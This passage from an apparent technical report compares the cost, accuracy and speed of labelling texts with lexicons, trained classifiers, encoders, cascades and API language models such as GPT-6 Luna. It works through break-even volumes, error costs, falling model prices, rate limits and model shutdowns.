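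| SST-2 film phrases | 94.4 | 94.4 | $7.79 | $192.48 | $7.80 |
| AG News topics | 94.6 | 91.4 | $10.00 | $276.00 | $11.14 |
| DBPedia categories | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7.03 | $463.20 | $18.63 |

GPT-4o cost 25 to 66 times as much as the most accurate encoder. Luna would cost about the same as that encoder on three of the datasets and 2.6 times as much on the fourth. An encoder that serves live requests this way therefore no longer has a large cost advantage. Encoders are still much cheaper for big batches on a GPU, where they cost $0.22 to $1.30 per million short texts. Luna's $7.80 for SST-2 is 6 to 35 times as much.

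This calculation covers only the price. None of the studies discussed here tested Luna on these four datasets, so it may be more or less accurate than GPT-4o.

The encoders' accuracy also depended on many labels, from 25,000 for IMDB to 560,000 for DBPedia. Valdes Gonzalez didn't have to pay for these labels because the datasets are public. At 17 cents each, the IMDB labels alone would cost over $4,000.

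The paper also claims that the small classifiers respond 10 to 100 times faster, but its measurements mostly show a smaller gap. Claude's median response time was up to 14 times DistilBERT's. GPT-4o took at most four times as long as DistilBERT, and on IMDB it was faster than BERT and RoBERTa.

### A terrorism database

Meher's study found the largest accuracy advantage for trained classifiers. The task was to label incidents from the Global Terrorism Database with one or more of nine attack types. An answer counted as correct only if all nine yes-or-no decisions were right. Meher trained the classifiers on incidents before 2017 and tested them on later ones. The scores below come from a sample of 2,000.

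| Model | Trained on the task? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | yes | 79.7% |
| ModernBERT | yes | 75.8% |
| ConflLlama (8 billion parameters) | yes | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | 65.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | no | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 31.3% |

ConfliBERT is an encoder with 110 million parameters, pretrained on 33 million tokens of text about conflict. DeepSeek V3.2 has about 6,200 times as many parameters.

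Meher's prompt listed the nine categories without defining them or giving examples, which may have lowered the language models' scores. Human coders use the category "unknown" according to habits that can't be inferred from its name, and the three commercial models had F1 scores below 0.1 on it, compared with over 0.6 for the two encoders. On bombings, which are easy to recognise from the description, Gemini matched the encoders.

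Paying for an API may now be cheaper than fine-tuning, although Meher argues the opposite. At 350 input tokens and 30 output tokens per incident, labelling the whole test set of 37,709 incidents costs $1.89 on GPT-6 Luna, compared with $18.85 on Claude Haiku 4.5 in February and $5 to $15 for fine-tuning. Luna's accuracy on this task is unknown.

### Rules that only the labels reveal

A more capable model won't necessarily solve the problem with "unknown". Šuppa and Kopčan studied this with Jev, a typed decision model. These products, the first of which came out in September 2026, take a text and a question with fixed answers and return a probability for each answer, without any training by the user.

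The researchers replaced the methods in 24 published papers with Jev, using each paper's test data and category definitions. Jev did as well as the original method on all eight test sets where the original hadn't been trained on the paper's labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had.

The most common reason was that annotators followed a rule that can't be guessed from the category's name. In one set of hateful posts, the annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. Writing such rules into the questions raised scores by only 2.5 points on average.

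Labelled examples helped much more. Šuppa and Kopčan gave several methods the same 500 training labels, plus another set for choosing between versions, and measured how much of the gap between Jev and the original methods each one closed. A fine-tuned encoder closed a median of 59%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger open-weight language model, closed 97% and took about an hour on an H100, or $3. It is a strong option for hard categories, but processing each text costs far more than with an encoder.

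### Tests with models from 2026

Several studies from the second half of 2026 use newer language models, though only some of them are current. Three found little difference between fine-tuned encoders and language models:

- In *NEPSEE* (2026), a test of Nepali sentiment with three categories, the best encoder had an F1 score of 0.877 and was about equal to language models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The best TF-IDF classifier scored 0.766.
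- In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026), an encoder with 300 million parameters got 61.9% right across 11 categories, and GPT-5.4 got 61.3%.
- In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), the best encoder scored 0.831 at detecting anxiety in social media posts, between GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846.

Sada and colleagues' results depend on the task. Trained on 10,000 labeled texts, DistilBERT classified 90.6% of news topics correctly, compared with 89.0% for Qwen3.6-27B. On Amazon reviews, DistilBERT scored 93.5% and Qwen 97.8%. They tested the language models on only 500 texts, so the 1.6-point gap on news topics could be chance, but the 4.3-point gap on Amazon reviews is too large to be.

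Larger models did no better on news. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters got 84.8%, which Sada and colleagues attribute to its tendency to reason at length about a simple question. The Amazon result may overstate the language models' accuracy, because they have probably seen many of those reviews in training. On a sentiment dataset that they were less likely to have seen, Naive Bayes got 81.7%, compared with 73.0% for the language model.

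### Where trained classifiers do worse

Weisser and Lukassen trained classifiers with very few labels to predict whether a customer intended to leave a telecom company. They had 317 examples of short chatbot messages, each paired with a company or with none. Each classifier was trained on about 250 examples and tested on the rest.

| System | F1 | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | 0.62 | about $0.01 |
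| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 0.65 | about $0.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.90 | $33 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.90 | $58 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.94 | $684 |
| d1.2-ultra, a typed decision model | 0.94 | $9 |

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder computes for a text. The researchers trained only the logistic regression that uses these embeddings, so a fully fine-tuned encoder might have done better.

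The classifiers did worst when the correct label depended on the company. "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" means a lost customer for Swisscom and a new one for Salt. The two classifiers labeled 51% and 60% of such messages correctly, about as well as guessing, while Luna labeled 93% correctly. A linear classifier would need examples of customers leaving and joining each company, but a language model can infer from the sentence which company the customer is leaving and which they are joining.

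Classifiers need many labeled examples of rare categories, even when the dataset is large. Only 613 of Meher's 170,623 training incidents were hijackings. The fine-tuned ModernBERT found 40 of the 154 hijackings in the test set, although Meher had weighted each hijacking 136 times as heavily as a bombing during training. ConfliBERT found 98. Gemini 3 Flash had a slightly higher average F1 than ModernBERT when every category counted equally (0.60 against 0.58).

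Someone with no labeled examples would have to label about 25,000 random texts to find 100 in a category that makes up 0.4% of them, which would cost more than $4,000. Yugabyte, the database company with the support tickets, had only 26 unhappy customers in five years, which is very few examples to train on. For rare categories, even a keyword list can do better than a trained classifier. In the Telegram study, a keyword dictionary had a higher average F1 across categories than the logistic regression, although the regression was right more often overall.

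Changing the categories is also expensive. If a shop splits its complaints into late deliveries and faulty products, someone has to relabel the existing complaints before retraining the classifier. With a language model, the shop can edit a sentence in the prompt and check the results on a small sample.

A linear classifier needs labelled examples in each language, because the weights it learns for English words don't apply to Nepali ones. At 1,000 labels per language, ten languages would cost $1,667. An encoder trained on many languages can apply some of what it learns in one language to another, and *NEPSEE* shows that encoders can match much larger models in a language with relatively little text online. But the encoders still needed labelled Nepali sentences, while the language models used none.

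Some labels also depend on knowledge that isn't in the training examples. One of Cunha and colleagues' datasets contains questions of about ten words each, sorted by the kind of answer they need, such as a person or a place. The support vector machine scored 68.8 and RoBERTa 95.5, probably because RoBERTa had already learned from ordinary text how such questions work. Subtler judgements can also be too hard for an encoder. In the study of emotions in app reviews, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash clearly beat every fine-tuned encoder, but Gemini took more than a second per sentence, at least 351 times as long as the encoders.

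## At what volume does the cheaper method pay for itself?

Lexicons and trained classifiers cost less to run than language models, but they usually take more work to set up. That work costs about the same for a thousand texts as for a billion. The break-even volume is the number of texts at which the lower running cost has repaid the extra work:

break-even volume = extra set-up cost / saving per text

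Suppose that replacing a language model with a classifier takes $5,000 of extra work, and that the classifier costs almost nothing to run. GPT-6 Luna costs $17.50 per million short reviews, so the classifier pays for itself after about 286 million reviews. The break-even point is about 2.9 million reviews for GPT-6 Astra, which costs $1,750 per million, and about 3.6 million for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $1,400.

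Price cuts in 2026 raised the break-even volume quickly. At the June launch price that Woolf gives for GPT-5.6 Luna, it was 28 million reviews. The July cut raised it to 139 million, and GPT-6 Luna doubled that in September. OpenAI said the July cut could make some jobs economical to run broadly, including the classification of customer interactions.

### Five methods at three volumes

The next table uses the earlier rates of $100 an hour for an engineer and 17 cents for a label. It counts only work that a language model wouldn't need, so it leaves out the few hundred labelled texts that any method needs for testing. The lexicon gets eight hours of an engineer's time to check the word list against real reviews. The linear classifier gets 15 hours and 3,000 labels, and the encoder gets 30 hours and 12,000 labels. These are assumptions, and a real project could easily cost half or twice as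 much.

| Method | Extra set-up | Running cost per million | 1 million texts | 100 million | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | $800 | $0.02 | $800 | $802 | $1,000 |
| Linear classifier | $2,000 | $0.01 | $2,000 | $2,001 | $2,100 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | $5,000 | $1 | $5,001 | $5,100 | $15,000 |
| Small-tier model (GPT-6 Luna) | – | $17.50 | $17.50 | $1,750 | $175,000 |
| Frontier model (GPT-6.2 Astra) | – | $1,400 | $1,400 | $140,000 | $14 million |

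At a million texts, the small-tier model is by far the cheapest. The lexicon becomes cheaper than that model at about 46 million texts, the linear classifier at 114 million and the encoder at 303 million. If the labels are free, as they are for a shop with star ratings, the encoder's break-even volume falls to 182 million.

A trained classifier also needs upkeep. Fresh labels cost $333 a year, and a day of an engineer's time each quarter adds $3,200 a year. The encoder saves $16.50 per million texts, so it has to process about 214 million texts a year to cover its upkeep. Below that volume, it never repays the set-up cost, unless someone using a language model would have paid for the same checks.

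### Longer texts, discounts and shared instructions

The break-even volume depends on the language model's price for the job, which varies much more than the cost of the cheap methods. The table shows the break-even volume for the same $5,000 of extra work, ignoring the cost of running the cheaper method.

| Job on GPT-6 Luna | Cost per million texts | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Short review | $17.50 | 286 million |
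| Short review, results within 8 hours | $10.50 | 476 million |
| Short review, 20 per call | $12.75 | 392 million |
| Short review, 500 reasoning tokens each | $267.50 | 19 million |
| Web page, 1,000 input tokens | $102.50 | 49 million |
| 50-token text, 2,000-token instructions | $207.50 | 24 million |
| The same, instructions cached | $27.50 | 182 million |
| The same, 20 texts per call, no caching | $17.50 | 286 million |

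The second row uses the 40% discount that OpenAI gives on background requests with an eight-hour window.

Putting several texts in one call spreads the cost of the instructions over all of them. This saves little on the reviews, where instructions make up only 50 of the 150 tokens in the table's estimate, but it cuts the cost of the job with the long manual by more than 90%. However, the model may skip a text or attach a label to the wrong one, and a failed call loses 20 labels instead of one. Anyone who does this should compare the accuracy of batched and single calls on a labelled sample.

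A provider's batch job avoids that risk because the model still handles each text in its own call. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs (2026)* tested language models on political science texts. In that test, OpenAI's batch service completed 7,605 requests to GPT-5.5 without an error, for about $14.

The same study shows roughly what a real research project costs. Labelling its 16,425 texts, across 34 tasks, cost about $4 with GPT-5.4 nano, or $244 per million texts. That is 14 times the price of labelling the short reviews with GPT-6 Luna. Even at that rate, a $5,000 replacement would have to label about 20 million texts to pay for itself, over a thousand times as many as the study had.

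### The cost of a mistake

These figures treat every method as equally accurate, although the lexicon in particular usually isn't. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use the term "price of error" for the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake. In its simplest form, their rule is to choose the method with the lowest value of

cost per text = running cost + error rate × price of error

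Suppose GPT-6 Luna is right on 10 more texts in 100 than a lexicon. Over a million texts, Luna costs about $17.50 more and makes 100,000 fewer mistakes. Even at volumes so large that set-up costs don't matter, the lexicon is cheaper overall only if a mistake costs less than $0.000175 ($17.50 / 100,000). Someone paid $20 an hour earns that in about a thirtieth of a second, so the language model is cheaper if anyone has to notice and correct the wrong labels. The lexicon can still be cheaper where no single label matters, for example when a company only tracks a monthly average and the errors largely cancel out.

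Most published estimates of the cost of an error are far above this threshold. Zellinger and Thomson suggest about $1 for an error in a search on a shopping site and more than $100 for one in medical notes. They estimate the cost of a wrong diagnosis from malpractice claims, without counting the harm to the patient. A doctor makes roughly 100,000 diagnoses for each claim, about one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, and two thirds of claims follow a real error, so about one error in 1,500 leads to a claim. At $500,000 a claim, that comes to $333 per error, though they also give a rounder figure of $1,000.

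Zellinger and Thomson conclude that users automating meaningful work should typically choose the most powerful model. They tested this on difficult mathematics problems, where reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than a cent. The advice applies less well to classification, because a more expensive model is not always more accurate. On Yugabyte's support tickets, Vidigal found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified fewer unhappy customers than the much cheaper Haiku 4.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, cost less than a hundredth as much as Opus.

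When the more expensive model is more accurate, the same calculation gives the cost of each avoided mistake. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $1,382.50 more per million reviews than Luna. If it is right on two more reviews in 100, each avoided mistake costs about 7 cents. In the political science study, GPT-5.5 would have cost $67 more than GPT-5.4 nano and raised the average F1 score from 0.632 to 0.660. If that gain meant 2.8 more correct labels in 100, each avoided mistake cost about 15 cents, nearly as much as paying a person to label the text.

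A trained classifier can also be the more accurate method, and then the break-even volume drops sharply:

break-even volume = extra set-up cost / (saving per text + mistakes avoided per text × price of error)

If each mistake costs one cent, a $5,000 classifier that is right on 5 more texts in 100 than Luna saves $0.0005 per text in mistakes. That is almost 30 times what it saves in tokens, so it pays for itself after fewer than 10 million texts, compared with 286 million from token savings alone. If each mistake costs $1, it pays for itself after 100,000 texts. Meher's best encoder was right on about 14 more terrorism incidents in 100 than Gemini 3 Flash. At $1 per mistake, a $5,000 encoder with that advantage would have paid for itself on the 37,709 incidents in the test set.

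Some mistakes can cost much more than others. If each check takes a minute and staff time costs $100 an hour, checking Gemini 3 Flash's 54 false alarms at Yugabyte would cost $90, or about $5 for each of the 17 unhappy customers it found. The company is therefore better off with a method that flags too many tickets than one that flags too few, even if it makes more mistakes in total.

### Payback when prices keep falling

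Unlike someone with a fixed set of texts, a company that classifies texts every day has to consider future prices, because the replacement saves less each year as the language model gets cheaper.

Let S be what the company now spends on the language model in a year, and suppose the price falls at a steady log rate r while the volume stays the same. After t years, the company is spending S × e^(−rt) a year. Adding this up over all future years gives:

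all future spending = S / r

If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, Roodman's average rate, r is ln 13, or 2.56, and all future spending equals 0.39 years of today's bill. A company that now spends $100,000 a year would spend $39,000 more in total, however long it continued. A replacement that costs more than that to set up would never pay for itself, even if it were free to run.

At Zhu's rate of 0.51, all future spending adds up to about two years of spending at today's level. The 95% interval for the rate is 0.11 to 0.89, so the total could be anywhere from about one to nine years of such spending.

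*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital (2026)* gives a rate of price decline between Zhu's and Roodman's. Its hedonic index, which weights models by the tokens they process, fell 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. At that rate, all future spending would total about 0.8 times today's annual bill. The prices of models already on sale fell only 14% a year on average. Weighted by use, they rose about 11% a year, because Google and DeepSeek raised the low launch prices of two popular models. A buyer who never switches models should therefore assume a roughly constant price.

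A replacement that costs F pays for itself after a time of −ln(1 − rF/S) / r, or never if rF is larger than S. The table applies this formula to a $5,000 replacement for a service that spends $6,388 a year classifying a million short texts a day on GPT-6 Luna.

| Price trend | Log rate per year | All future spending, in years of today's bill | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant price | 0 | no limit | 9 months |
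| OpenAI's cheapest model, 2024–2026 | 0.17 | 5.8 | 10 months |
| Zhu, hedonic | 0.51 | 2.0 | 12 months |
| Du, economy tier | 0.63 | 1.6 | 13 months |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, hedonic | 1.24 | 0.8 | 34 months |
| Roodman, average | 2.56 | 0.4 | never |

Growth in volume counteracts the falling price. If the number of texts grows at a log rate g, r − g replaces r. For a company whose volume rises 50% a year, g is 0.41, which cancels most of Zhu's 0.51 and raises future spending from two times today's annual bill to more than nine times.

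### Is the cheapest tier getting cheaper?

A company that sorts reviews uses the cheapest models, and the fast rates may not apply to them. The next table lists the cheapest model in each of OpenAI's main families, with prices from OpenAI's price list and dates for the Luna models from Woolf. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes that model as roughly equivalent to the earlier "nano" tier, so the comparison is reasonable.

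| Model | Date | Input / output price | A million reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $25.50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | $0.10 / $0.40 | $17.00 |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | $0.05 / $0.40 | $9.50 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | by May 2026 | $0.20 / $1.25 | $36.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at launch | June 2026 | $1.00 / $6.00 | $180.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | July 2026 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $36.00 |
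| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $17.50 |

From the first row to the last, the cost fell by about 16% a year (a log rate of 0.17), but the fall was not steady. GPT-6 Luna costs slightly more than GPT-4.1 nano did 17 months earlier, and almost twice as much as GPT-5 nano.

For simple, high-volume work, the slow rates of price decline near the top of the payback table are therefore probably the better guide, and a replacement that pays for itself within a year at today's price is fairly safe. The main risk to the owner of a new classifier is a sudden price cut, like the one that took 80% off GPT-5.6 Luna in a day. Hosts of very small open models already charge less than OpenAI's list prices.

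### A shop with a million reviews

The shop pays $17.50 to sort a million reviews with GPT-6 Luna, or $8.75 with Claude Haiku 5.5 as a batch job. An engineer who costs $100 an hour earns $17.50 in ten and a half minutes, so a simpler method that takes longer than that to set up can't save the shop money on this job. Sorting a million new reviews every year for ten years would cost only $175 at GPT-6 Luna's current price.

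Labelling 300 reviews to test the model costs $50, almost three times as much as using it to sort all one million reviews. A lexicon makes sense only if the shop already has one running and just needs a trend.

### A firm that monitors 100 million posts a day

At this volume, the running cost matters. The table assumes posts as short as the reviews and leaves out staff.

| Method | Per day | Per year |
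|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | $1 | $365 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | $100 | $36,500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, batch | $875 | $319,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, results within 8 hours | $1,050 | $383,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $1,750 | $639,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $140,000 | $51 million |

A $5,000 encoder pays for itself in about three days against Luna's list price and in a week against Haiku's batch price, so falling prices hardly matter. Staff costs matter more. With one full-time engineer at $180,000 a year, the encoder still saves about $103,000 a year compared with Haiku, but if it needs two, Haiku is cheaper.

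Accuracy could still reverse the result. If Luna is right on one more post in 100 than the encoder, it makes a million fewer mistakes a day for an extra $1,650, or less than a fifth of a cent each. A firm whose clients act on individual posts, such as reports of a dangerous product, might pay that, but one that sells daily averages probably wouldn't.

The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, has long used word lists to score the tone of articles. Around the start of 2020, it compared these scores with scores from Google's neural language service for 103 million English-language articles. If those articles averaged 1,000 tokens each, including instructions, GPT-6 Luna could score them all for about $10,600.

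The GDELT Project's *Large Language Models (LLMs) + Planetary-Scale Realtime Data*, an undated post that seems to be from ChatGPT's early days, warned that LLMs might cost too much to run on the project's data streams and recommended lightweight filters to find the relevant material. The price of the cheapest models has fallen sharply since, but at 100 million texts a day, filtering first is still cheaper, though by a much smaller margin.

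### A filter over ten billion web pages

Suppose a company wants to pick out the useful pages from a collection of ten billion, and each page takes 1,000 input tokens including the instructions. Using GPT-6 Luna would cost about $1.03 million, and GPT-6.2 Astra $82 million. A linear classifier would cost about $5,600, even if each page took 50 times as long to process as the short chatbot messages that Weisser and Lukassen timed. At this scale, the classifier saves so much that its set-up cost hardly matters.

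Renting machines is also much cheaper than using an API here. An H100 running an 8-billion-parameter model at the earlier estimate of 50,000 tokens a second would need about 56,000 hours, or $164,000 at late-November rents. The cost of an encoder is less certain. The speed Dube and colleagues measured, adjusted for longer texts, implies about $260,000, but their set-up was probably much slower than it could have been. DistilBERT needs about a 120th of the arithmetic of the 8-billion-parameter model, so a well-tuned encoder should cost only a small fraction of $164,000.

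The company also loses little when it misjudges a page. If Luna judges 10 more pages in 100 correctly than the linear classifier does, using it on all ten billion pages avoids a billion mistakes for about $1 million, or a tenth of a cent each. Wrongly dropping one page rarely does that much harm, unless the classifier keeps making the same kind of mistake and removes nearly everything on some subject or in some dialect.

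### Speed, rate limits and models that disappear

Some methods are too slow for certain jobs, whatever their price. A website that checks each comment before showing it needs even the slowest answers to arrive quickly. On news topics, Valdes Gonzalez found that the slowest 1% of responses took at least 4.6 seconds from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2 seconds from GPT-4o, compared with about half a second from the encoders. Newer small-tier models may respond faster.

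A slower response also costs money when a person is waiting for it. On short film phrases, GPT-4o's median response took 0.28 seconds longer than DistilBERT's. For someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, that delay costs about half a cent, or 270 times the price of running GPT-6 Luna on a short review. In Zellinger and Thomson's mathematics test, reasoning models were worth using once a mistake cost at least one cent. Pricing the wait at $10 a minute raised that threshold to $10.

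Providers also limit how much each customer can send. In September 2025, the highest standard limit for GPT-5 mini was 180 million tokens a minute, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and ScriptByAI (2025) lists a limit of 30,000 requests a minute. The monitoring firm would need only 11 million tokens a minute, but at one post per call it would make about 69,000 requests, so it would have to put at least three posts in each call. Anthropic's top standard limit at the time was 2 million input tokens a minute, about a fifth of what the firm needs. Filtering the ten billion web pages at one page per call would take 231 days under GPT-5 mini's request limit. Limits for current models may be higher, and large customers can negotiate, but a buyer should check the limits before planning a job this size.

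A lexicon or linear classifier works offline, for example on a ship or on a phone with no signal. A small open-weight model does too, if the device has enough memory.

The last problem, for anyone who needs the same method for years, is that providers shut models down. Customers can keep using a deprecated OpenAI model until its shutdown date, after which the standard API rejects every request. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5 nano, six months after the notice and 16 months after the model's release. endoflife.date, a site that tracks when products lose support, lists GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, which costs 84% more for the short reviews. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service, and models that customers have already fine-tuned will stop working when their base models do. Customers can still use their labels to train another model, but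 they lose the rest of the set-up work.

For a two-year study, inconsistent labels are a bigger problem than the price. A new model can label the same texts differently, which, as with the update to VADER, can look like a change in opinion. Relabelling everything with the new model solves this, and is cheap for a million texts but not for ten billion. A researcher who can't relabel everything can run both models on the same few thousand texts before the old one shuts down, and measure how often they disagree. Labelling 5,000 short texts with GPT-6 Luna costs about nine cents.

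## How can cheap methods and language models be combined?

A cheap method can label the easy texts and pass the hard ones to a language model, or a keyword list can remove irrelevant texts before the language model reads the rest. A language model can also label the examples that train a small classifier. If the question is about the collection as a whole, the language model may only need to read a small sample of it. The price cuts of 2026 have made some of these combinations much less useful.

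### Passing on the uncertain texts

In a cascade, a cheap method labels every text and gives each label a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the software sends the text to a costlier model. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) gives the cost as:

average cost = cheap method's cost + share passed on × language model's cost

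The table applies this to a million short reviews, with an encoder that costs $1 per million.

| Share passed on | Encoder, then GPT-6 Luna | Encoder, then GPT-6.2 Astra | Luna, then GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.88 | $71 | $87.50 |
| 20% | $4.50 | $281 | $297.50 |
| 50% | $9.75 | $701 | $717.50 |
| Costlier model alone | $17.50 | $1,400 | $1,400 |

An encoder that replaces Luna entirely recovers its $5,000 set-up cost after 303 million texts, and one that passes hard texts on to Luna takes even longer. An encoder that passes 20% of texts to GPT-6.2 Astra recovers the cost after about 4.5 million. Using Luna in place of the encoder costs only slightly more and needs no training labels, so it is probably the better first step for most people who want a frontier model for their hard texts.

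A cascade saves less when the two models are closer in cost. In *UCCI* (2026), a test on search queries from a photo management system, the large model cost 3.02 times as much as the small one. Passing 30% of the queries on to the large model would save 37% compared with using it for everything, and passing on more than 67% would cost more than using it for everything. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 80 times as much as Luna, so passing 30% of queries from Luna to Astra would save 69%.

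### A cascade at Walmart

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues at Walmart (2026) sorted about 10,000 survey responses into 16 topics. They trained a RoBERTa encoder on 21,000 labelled responses and validated it on another 9,000. RoBERTa had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5 with a few examples in its prompt. When they sent GPT-3.5 only the responses on which RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5, the combined F1 score rose to 97.5%, at 4.4% of the inference cost of using GPT-3.5 alone.

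GPT-3.5 improved the result despite being the weaker model because it only had to beat RoBERTa on the responses where RoBERTa was unsure. If 4.4% of the cost means about 440 responses, a gain of 1.5 points (roughly 150 responses) implies that GPT-3.5 corrected about a third of those 440, after subtracting any it made worse. It would have introduced errors on other responses. For example, it classified the answer "Snack" as no complaint, when the correct topic was benefits.

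The 4.4% figure excludes the cost of hand labelling, which the researchers put at about $11,000, using a 2023 estimate. Their most expensive GPT-3.5 set-up cost $44 for all 10,000 responses, so the cascade saved at most $42. At that rate, it would have to process about 2.6 million responses before the savings covered the cost of labelling.

OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 long ago, and at current prices the cascade would save little money. If each call took 1,000 input tokens, which leaves room for 16 topic definitions, GPT-6 Luna would label all 10,000 responses for about $1.03, and the cascade would save 98 cents of that. Luna may well score above 83%, but Mathur and colleagues leave tests of current models to future work. The reason to build this cascade today would be accuracy, if RoBERTa, which learned the company's categories from 21,000 examples, still beats the language model on most responses.

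### When the cheap method is confidently wrong

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) points out that passing a text on improves the result only if the cheap method is wrong and the next model is right. If the cheap method is wrong but confident, the text never reaches the language model. VADER, for example, gives the sarcastic review "Great, the battery lasted a whole hour" a score of 0.62 and the single word "good" a score of 0.44. A cascade that passes on texts with scores between −0.5 and 0.5 would recheck "good" at extra cost and accept the sarcastic review as praise.

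Suppose a linear classifier mislabels 15 of 100 texts. Its confidence score is low for 20 texts, which include nine of the mistakes, and high for the other 80, which include six. A language model then relabels the 20 and gets one wrong, so the cascade makes seven mistakes. Even a perfect language model would leave the six among the other 80 texts. If the same language model gets five wrong when it labels all 100, using it alone is more accurate. With Luna as the language model, the cascade saves $14 per million texts compared with using Luna alone but makes 20,000 more mistakes, so it is worth using only if a mistake costs less than about 0.07 cents.

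The price of error also determines which texts to pass on. A call to the language model is worth making if the expected improvement in accuracy, multiplied by the price of error, exceeds the cost of the call. If a mistake costs one cent, a call to GPT-6.2 Astra has to raise the chance of a correct label by at least 14 percentage points, while a call to Luna has to raise it by only 0.2 points. Nearly every text is then worth passing to Luna, and the cascade has no purpose, unless the cheap method is more accurate than Luna on the texts it is confident about.

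Zellinger and Thomson found something similar on difficult mathematics problems. A large model alone typically beat a cascade when a mistake cost 10 cents or more, but a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B was better at up to $10,000 per mistake. Llama was fairly weak on its own, but its confidence scores evidently separated right answers from wrong ones well.

Other tests are more favourable to cascades. Bouchard tested cascades built from eight older models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and found that the best pairs were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Adding more models to a pair did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never raised it by more than 0.43 points. Confidence scores partly reflect how hard a question is for any model, so a longer cascade passes on many questions that the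 later models also get wrong.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) studied educational scoring with small models that passed uncertain decisions to larger models from the same developer. This cut costs by 76% for Claude, 49% for GPT and 81% for Gemini. Claude and GPT showed no statistically detectable loss of agreement, although the Claude result was too uncertain to rule out a noticeable loss.

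Confidence scores can be hard to get from a language model. Valdes Gonzalez notes that an encoder gives a probability for each category, while a provider's API typically returns only the answer, or a measure that isn't comparable between versions and providers. One workaround is to ask the cheap model twice, with the question worded differently, and send the texts where its answers differ to the more expensive model. With Luna, the second question adds $17.50 per million reviews, which is small compared with the cost of Astra. This method won't catch mistakes the cheap model makes both times.

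Anyone who runs a cascade should hand-check a random sample of the confident labels as well as the uncertain ones, and repeat the check when the texts change.

### Using a language model to label training data

A language model can also replace the people who label examples for a small classifier. At about 17 cents a label, people would label 20,000 reviews for $3,333. GPT-6 Astra would label them for $35, GPT-6.2 Astra for $28 and Luna for 35 cents. The $35 excludes reasoning tokens. With 500 of them per review, GPT-6 Astra would cost $535.

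The encoder in the earlier break-even calculation cost $5,000 to set up, including $2,000 for 12,000 labels. GPT-6 Astra could produce those labels for $21, though the engineer's work would still be needed. The saving lowers the break-even volume against Luna from 303 million texts to about 183 million. Training an encoder on a language model's labels suits someone who has a very large number of texts or needs a classifier that works offline.

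A classifier trained on a language model's labels inherits some of the model's errors. Training on many examples partly averages out random errors, but the classifier learns errors that follow a pattern. For example, Šuppa and Kopčan's typed decision model applied the label "Incitement to Violence" more literally than the human annotators did, and a classifier trained on its labels would probably do the same.

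Testing the classifier on more machine labels would hide this problem. Suppose a language model labels 90% of reviews correctly as positive or negative, and the classifier agrees with it on 95%. The classifier's real accuracy could be from 85% to 95%, depending on whether it disagrees where the language model was right or where it was wrong. Only hand-labelled texts can show which, and 300 of them cost $50.

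Providers also restrict what customers may train on their models' output. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* bans using output to develop competing models but allows classifiers if the customer doesn't distribute or sell them to others. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement keeps the ban "except for a Permitted Exception", which the contract defines separately. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, forbid using its services to build a competing product or train competing AI models without its approval. An older copy from Anthropic has much the same clause.

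A shop that sorts its own reviews probably doesn't compete with either company, but a firm that sells its classifier has more reason to ask a lawyer, or to label its data with an open-weight model whose licence allows this use.

### Filtering by keyword first

When most of a collection is irrelevant, a keyword list can remove much of it at almost no cost. Suppose a phone maker wants to find battery complaints in 10 million posts, and 100,000 of the posts contain one. A narrow list ("battery", "charger") keeps 300,000 posts, including 80,000 of the complaints. A wider list, with phrases such as "died" and "plugged in", keeps a million posts, including 95,000 of the complaints.

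| Filter | Posts to label | Complaints lost | Cost with GPT-6 Luna | Cost with GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 0 | $175 | $14,000 |
| Wide list | 1 million | 5,000 | $17.50 | $1,400 |
| Narrow list | 300,000 | 20,000 | $5.25 | $420 |

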